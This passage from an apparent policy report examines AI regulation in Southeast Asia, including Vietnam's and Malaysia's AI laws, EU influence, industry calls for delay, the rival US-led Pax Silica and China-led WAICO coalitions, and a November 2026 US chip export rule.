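Malaysia's plans sound the most like the EU's. Its AI governance bill would regulate developers and deployers over the life of an AI system (The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework*, 2026). High-risk systems would face testing, human oversight and stricter safety controls (The Star's *Gobind*, 2026). But Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, has also called the bill a preventive layer on top of existing laws (quoted in The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind*, 2026). In November, he told parliament that the bill would introduce incident reporting, and that the government was working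 on mandatory responses to risks such as children's emotional dependence on chatbots (Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official*, 2026). These descriptions leave open how the bill will define high risk, which is where Vietnam and the EU differ most.

Singapore supervises banks' use of AI without an AI statute. According to Kashyap, the Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed this use in 2024 and published good practices. It expects banks to test AI systems before and after introducing them and to keep records for inspection. It cannot fine a bank merely for departing from this guidance, but it can consider the departure when assessing the bank's risks. A loan-scoring system in Singapore may therefore get closer scrutiny than one in a country with an AI law and few inspectors. Indonesia's banking regulator has also issued guidance on AI, separately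 from the two presidential regulations.

### Borrowing from the EU or from common sources

Some observers see clear EU influence in Vietnam's AI law. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says the law takes many of its concepts from the EU AI Act. Digital Watch's *Vietnam AI Law establishes comprehensive risk based governance framework* says it closely mirrors the EU's law, with more emphasis on digital sovereignty.

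Han-Wei Liu of Singapore Management University concludes that Vietnam's law, Thailand's draft, Malaysia's proposal and Singapore's mix of guidance and existing law do not reproduce the EU's framework. The abstract of Liu's article appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026). The four share principles with the EU but differ sharply in scope, risk classification, institutions, liability and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under supervision. Liu finds that each country practises selective adaptation, meaning that it takes some foreign concepts and recombines them to suit its own institutions and aims.

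These readings conflict less than they seem to. Liu rejects strong versions of the de jure Brussels effect, in which countries copy EU law more or less whole. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted only that some countries would adopt some EU-inspired rules, and Vietnam's law fits that prediction well. The law is also consistent with Crum's view of the AI Act as one experiment among several, from which regulators copy selectively. Crum expects the EU to learn from other countries too, but so far Southeast Asia seems to have done most of the borrowing.

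Similar content does not prove that a country borrowed from the EU. Liu finds that ASEAN's guides overlap substantially with frameworks from the OECD, UNESCO, the UN General Assembly and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. Principles such as transparency and human oversight could have come from any of them. Vietnam's definition of an AI system is very close to the AI Act's, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because the AI Act's definition is very close to the OECD's. The only sign that Vietnam drew on the EU's version is that both put autonomy and adaptation near the start of the definition, while the OECD puts them at the end.

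Features that the common sources lack are better evidence of EU influence. Unlike the OECD's principles, Vietnam's law divides duties between providers and deployers and requires companies to prove conformity before a system goes into use. Its list of provider duties also closely follows the AI Act's. The EU is the most likely source, though some features could have come from Vietnam's existing product law or from South Korea's AI statute, which also requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative.

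Drafting records could help settle whether EU rules shaped Vietnam's AI law, especially if they showed officials working from the EU's text or changing a draft after the EU changed its own. European businesses had a chance to influence the law. EuroCham Vietnam's *EuroCham Contributed Inputs to Vietnam's First Law on AI* describes a consultation workshop in October 2025. American companies were also in contact with the drafters, so access alone is weak evidence of whose ideas prevailed.

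Vietnam's October 2025 draft was closer to the EU's timetable than the final law. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), the draft would have applied the bans after 12 months and the high-risk duties after 18. The National Assembly dropped this phasing and gave extra time only to systems already in use.

### Pressure to delay

On 27 February 2026, two days before the law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium. CCIA is a US trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google. CCIA (2026) argued that the implementing rules were unfinished and that Vietnam still had to build its capacity to assess systems. It cited delays in the EU and South Korea as precedents, although the EU's delay was still a proposal.

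Vietnam's AI law took effect as planned on 1 March 2026. In May, five American business groups complained in a letter (BSA, *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law*, 2026) that new systems had no grace period, and asked for one of 18 to 24 months from the law's effective date. They also warned of "avoidable friction" for American suppliers while the two countries were negotiating on trade. The government later granted a much shorter period, giving systems that go into operation within six months of 15 August 2026 until 1 March 2027 to comply.

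The companies' concern about readiness was reasonable. In early June, Tilleke & Gibbins found that the online portal where providers must report their systems had not opened, and that the government had announced no formal alternative. Kashyap accepts that there is a case for delay but notes that a delay would postpone only the AI-specific duties. Banks and hospitals would still have to obey consumer, data protection and licensing laws, and could test their systems in the meantime.

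The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects more broadly that exported EU rules harm poorer countries. Compliance costs could well be a heavier burden for small companies in Vietnam than for Google, and inspections will use scarce expertise. Vietnam has tried to limit the burden with free tools, help with assessment costs and exemptions for many internal and office systems. The law is too new to know whether this is enough. The EU would not be responsible for all of the harm, since Vietnam added several of the more demanding rules itself.

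The EU's delay of its high-risk duties makes the AI Act less useful as a model. Other governments can copy the text, but they cannot yet learn what those duties cost, how often inspectors find violations or whether the public is safer. Companies can also cite the delay to oppose any government that wants to move faster. Vietnam's last deadline for existing high-risk systems falls three months before the EU's duties for Annex III systems begin, so Vietnam may provide the first practical evidence about this kind of law. Malaysia's bill is due to reach parliament before either date.

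## How the United States and China compete for influence

Governments can shape how other countries handle AI by exporting rules, supplying technology and the standards that come with it, or inviting them to join a coalition, sometimes on condition that they stay out of a rival one. The EU relies mainly on rules. The United States and China increasingly rely on technology and coalitions, and each has launched a coalition since December 2025.

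The EU, the United States and China each use more than one method of influence. The EU's AI Act depends on European technical standards, which companies elsewhere may adopt along with the Act. In June 2026 the United States launched an AI Opportunity Statement, whose signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The statement comes close to exporting a view of how much to regulate. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (quoted in IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026)).

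China promotes what it calls digital sovereignty. In a July 2026 position paper, it argued that countries may "independently choose their paths" in digital technology, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Helberg has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". The two governments disagree about whose technology Southeast Asia should use, but neither is asking ASEAN to replace its soft law with anything like the AI Act.

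### Pax Silica and WAICO

Pax Silica is a US-led coalition on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries, including Singapore, signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The State Department wants members to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from "undue access, influence or control", as Giella reports in *How Trump's Pax Silica AI Hub Deal Could Impact Indigenous Peoples* (2026). The coalition's other stated purpose is to reduce "coercive dependencies", which Faye Simanjuntak (2026) of the Asia Society Policy Institute interprets as a reference to China.

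The declaration is not binding. Members gain access to shared investment opportunities, and the US government hopes to move them towards joint projects and export controls. The Philippines joined in April 2026 and has offered a 4,000-acre site on Luzon, its main island, for an industrial zone built around AI.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, has a more conventional form, in which governments join by signing its founding agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" through international cooperation. Its objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July 2026, and there were 38 signatories by mid-August. At its launch, President Xi Jinping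 promoted China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

Five of WAICO's founders are ASEAN members: Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar. Brunei and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), although news reports in November still listed only the original five. That brings the total to seven of ASEAN's eleven members. Two have signed up to Pax Silica, and none is known to have signed both.

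Indonesia seemed likely to be the first. In mid-November, unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post that they expected President Donald Trump to announce in Manila that Indonesia was joining Pax Silica. As of early December, there were no reports that it had joined.

### From an ultimatum to an offer

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling partners that they could not belong to both coalitions. Under its terms, members of Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that expected things of them at odds with what Washington expected. The draft did not name China, but an unnamed US official described its intention as "you can't have it both ways". It was undated, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it or whether the wording would change, according to AsiaOne's copy of the story, *US to tell partners they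 must pick sides in AI race* (2026).

The draft was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. Kazakhstan was the only country then known to belong to both coalitions. Within ASEAN, the demand would have mattered most to Singapore, which had helped found Pax Silica and had been invited to WAICO, and to any WAICO signatory that hoped to join the American side later.

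In July, analysts warned that Indonesia could lose access to American models and proprietary technology if it joined WAICO, as Yuniar (2026) reports in *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*. Airlangga Hartarto, the minister who signed for Indonesia, saw room for both the Chinese and US initiatives, according to Antara News' *Indonesia sees room for both China and US AI initiatives* (2026).

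By November Washington appeared to have softened its position. Unnamed sources told the South China Morning Post about a programme called AI Spark, which would give money and technical support to Southeast Asian governments that use American AI systems in public services. Governments outside Pax Silica could apparently take part. The terms are uncertain because the sources are unnamed and their account is taken here second-hand from *加入中国的，就别想加入美国的？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). The article also quoted Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Cha understood that the administration wanted commitments to favour American AI, but did not know whether Southeast Asian governments had accepted.

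If the reports are right, the United States was publicly asking for less but may have been seeking a larger commitment in practice. A government can withdraw from a non-binding declaration by sending a letter, but one that has built its tax or health services on a single country's models and cloud platforms would have to rebuild those services to stop relying on that country.

### What the Manila summit produced

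Trump reached Manila on 17 November, too late for the ASEAN summit, and met the region's leaders at a special US-ASEAN summit that evening. They agreed on ten principles for cooperation between governments and companies against online scams. *Trump wants to make a pitch for the US in ASEAN* (See, 2026) called this a relatively low-priority result and noted that there were no deals on AI. Kevin Chen of RSIS suggested that one reason for caution was that Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and the new Congress might hinder or distract from his foreign policy.

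The Philippines and the United States did not sign the framework for their industrial zone either. President Marcos said it was not on the agenda of the visit (Docot, 2026, *Marcos*). The Philippine ambassador in Washington had hoped to finish the framework before the summit, but later said the end of 2026 or early 2027 was more likely.

The American money for AI that Trump announced that day came through the Quad, which consists of the United States, Australia, India and Japan. Its leaders promised more than $85 million to expand access to "trusted AI ecosystems" across the Indo-Pacific. No ASEAN country belongs to the Quad. ASEAN's main digital outcome in Manila was DEFA, which its ministers had signed three days before Trump arrived.

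### The November chip rule

The day before Trump landed, the US Commerce Department filed a rule that had more immediate consequences for the region than anything the leaders agreed. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security set out two separate controls, although some press accounts described the rule, which took effect on 19 November, as a curb on Chinese access to servers in five countries.

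One US export control applies worldwide. Chinese companies that cannot buy the most advanced American chips have been able to rent time on them in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small number for a data centre that trains large models. Linked sites count together towards the threshold. The control also applies if a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after buying the chips. Centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence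 within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

The other control covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers may pass chips on to China. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to these countries unless the customer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States, in which case they only have to report the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

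The department's choice of countries does not follow the coalitions.

| ASEAN members | Coalition | Added to chip licensing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Pax Silica; invited to join WAICO | Yes |
| Philippines | Pax Silica | No |
| Indonesia, Malaysia | WAICO | Yes |
| Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Vietnam | WAICO | No |
| Thailand | None known | Yes |
| Timor-Leste | None known | No |

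Countries with a "no" in the last column may still need licences for chips, because the rule also restores older licence requirements for other groups of countries. Singapore went on the list despite being a founding member of Pax Silica, because of the risk that chips would be diverted. US agencies were already investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had illegally sent billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China.

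According to Garekar (2026), in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, Helberg tried to reassure the region on 1 December that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology, and that Washington wanted Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had offered to help with American checks on companies in Singapore.

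The US chip rule, like the EU AI Act, is a binding foreign law that applies to companies in Southeast Asia, and it is the largest example from outside the EU. Companies can avoid the AI Act by staying out of the European market, but data centres that need advanced American chips have few substitutes for them. The Commerce Department also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter controls. The EU has no comparable penalty for countries that decline to copy the AI Act.

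### Does ASEAN gain by working with all sides?

Diplomats use the term "multi-alignment" for cooperating with several rival powers at once. Applied to ASEAN as a body, the term partly describes the lack of a policy. In September 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, told parliament that ASEAN had no position on WAICO or Pax Silica, and that Singapore would weigh its own invitation alongside its wider relations with China and others (CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026)). Each member decides for itself, which is consistent with the ASEAN Way.

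There is a good case for keeping access to both American and Chinese AI, because a country that can use both is less exposed if either supplier restricts access. In June 2026 Washington abruptly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, and later reversed the decision. China has been considering limits on overseas access to some of its leading models. Not committing to one side may also bring better terms. After several ASEAN members had joined WAICO, the United States was reportedly preparing to offer them aid.

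Simanjuntak points out that Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia signed trade agreements with the United States that cover critical minerals, which brought many of the same economic benefits as Pax Silica without the formal alignment. Joining Pax Silica required little of Singapore and helped it balance close trade with China against close defence ties with the United States. In a 2026 survey by the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, 66.3 per cent of Singaporean respondents would have sided with China if forced to choose between it and the United States, up from 47.1 per cent a year earlier. In the Philippines, 76.8 per cent would have chosen the United States, and a common ASEAN position would have to satisfy both Singapore and the Philippines.

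Joanne Lin, a senior fellow at the same institute, doubts that countries will have to make an outright choice but thinks that "the space for maintaining technological neutrality is becoming increasingly constrained". Lin reasons that chips, data centres, cloud services and applications depend on one another, so a decision about one limits the others. The November rule illustrates this. A Malaysian company normally needs Washington to license the shipment before it can expand its data centre with the newest American chips. If it also rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, the worldwide control applies as well. These restrictions apply regardless of which coalitions Malaysia's government joins.

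Multi-alignment works better for governments signing declarations than for companies buying hardware, and it may work better for ASEAN's members than for ASEAN itself. Simanjuntak suggests that the members could bargain as a bloc, starting from DEFA's common standards, and ask for technology transfer or for notice before Washington restricts access to its models, but thinks this is unlikely to succeed. Several members had made their own deals before DEFA, and the Philippines and Indonesia, which have most of the region's critical minerals, have the most to gain from negotiating alone. With seven members in one coalition and two in the other, a proposal that favours either side is also unlikely to win consensus.

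Protesters in the Philippines raise a different objection, that these deals can harm local people. Opponents of the industrial zone fear that it will displace farmers and the indigenous Aeta people and strain scarce water supplies. GABRIELA, a women's organisation, accused the United States of turning the country into a "militarized industrial enclave". Human Rights Watch estimated that about 6,000 people joined the demonstrations in Manila in November and that police detained at least 245. Supporters of the zone expect investment and jobs. The objections count against the terms of one project more than against multi-alignment, since the Philippines has joined only the American coalition. But a government that gives up land for a place in a supply chain can lose support at home whichever power it deals with, and other ASEAN members that offer sites or minerals may face the same opposition.

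### Two meanings of "trustworthy"

Han-Wei Liu, who compared the region's laws, points out that "trustworthy" can describe how an AI system behaves, for instance whether it is accurate, fair and open to human control. It can also describe where the system comes from, including who made it and which government has power over the maker.

The ASEAN Guide uses the word to describe how a system behaves. Its seven principles cover matters such as bias, security and explanation, and a company can test for most of them without knowing the developer's nationality. American officials mostly use the word to refer to origin and control. "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question," Helberg said on 1 December. Officials also want to know who can use it from abroad, so the chip rule classifies customers by where they are headquartered.

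The same system can count as trusted under one meaning and not the other. Suppose the Singapore company from the earlier example builds its loan-scoring software on a Chinese open-weight model. The software might treat applicants fairly, explain its decisions and pass every test that ASEAN recommends, and still not count as trusted in an American-funded programme. A rival product built on an American model could qualify even if it discriminated against women. Origin can affect behaviour, because a foreign government may be able to force a supplier to hand over data or cut off a service. But it is little help in judging whether a particular loan decision was fair.

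Voluntary guidance cannot settle which meaning applies, because decision-makers do not have to follow it. A ministry choosing an AI system can use ASEAN's criteria, the State Department's or its own, while the US officials who grant chip licences apply American law. Even a binding ASEAN treaty could set the meaning only for members' own regulators and public purchases, and could not oblige the US government to license a chip.

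The EU is closer to ASEAN on this question than to the United States. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to American, Chinese and European providers, and depend mainly on what the system is for and how the provider built and tested it. The EU has also kept some contact with the American coalition, Pax Silica, attending its launch as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. It also depends on American suppliers, and European leaders argued for relying on them less after Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models in June.

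The EU can therefore offer a detailed method for judging AI systems to Southeast Asian governments that do not want to side with the United States or China. However, it controls access only to its own market. A company can use European methods to show a German bank that its software is safe, but a data centre operator in Johor or Batam that wants more advanced chips still has to satisfy the US Commerce Department.
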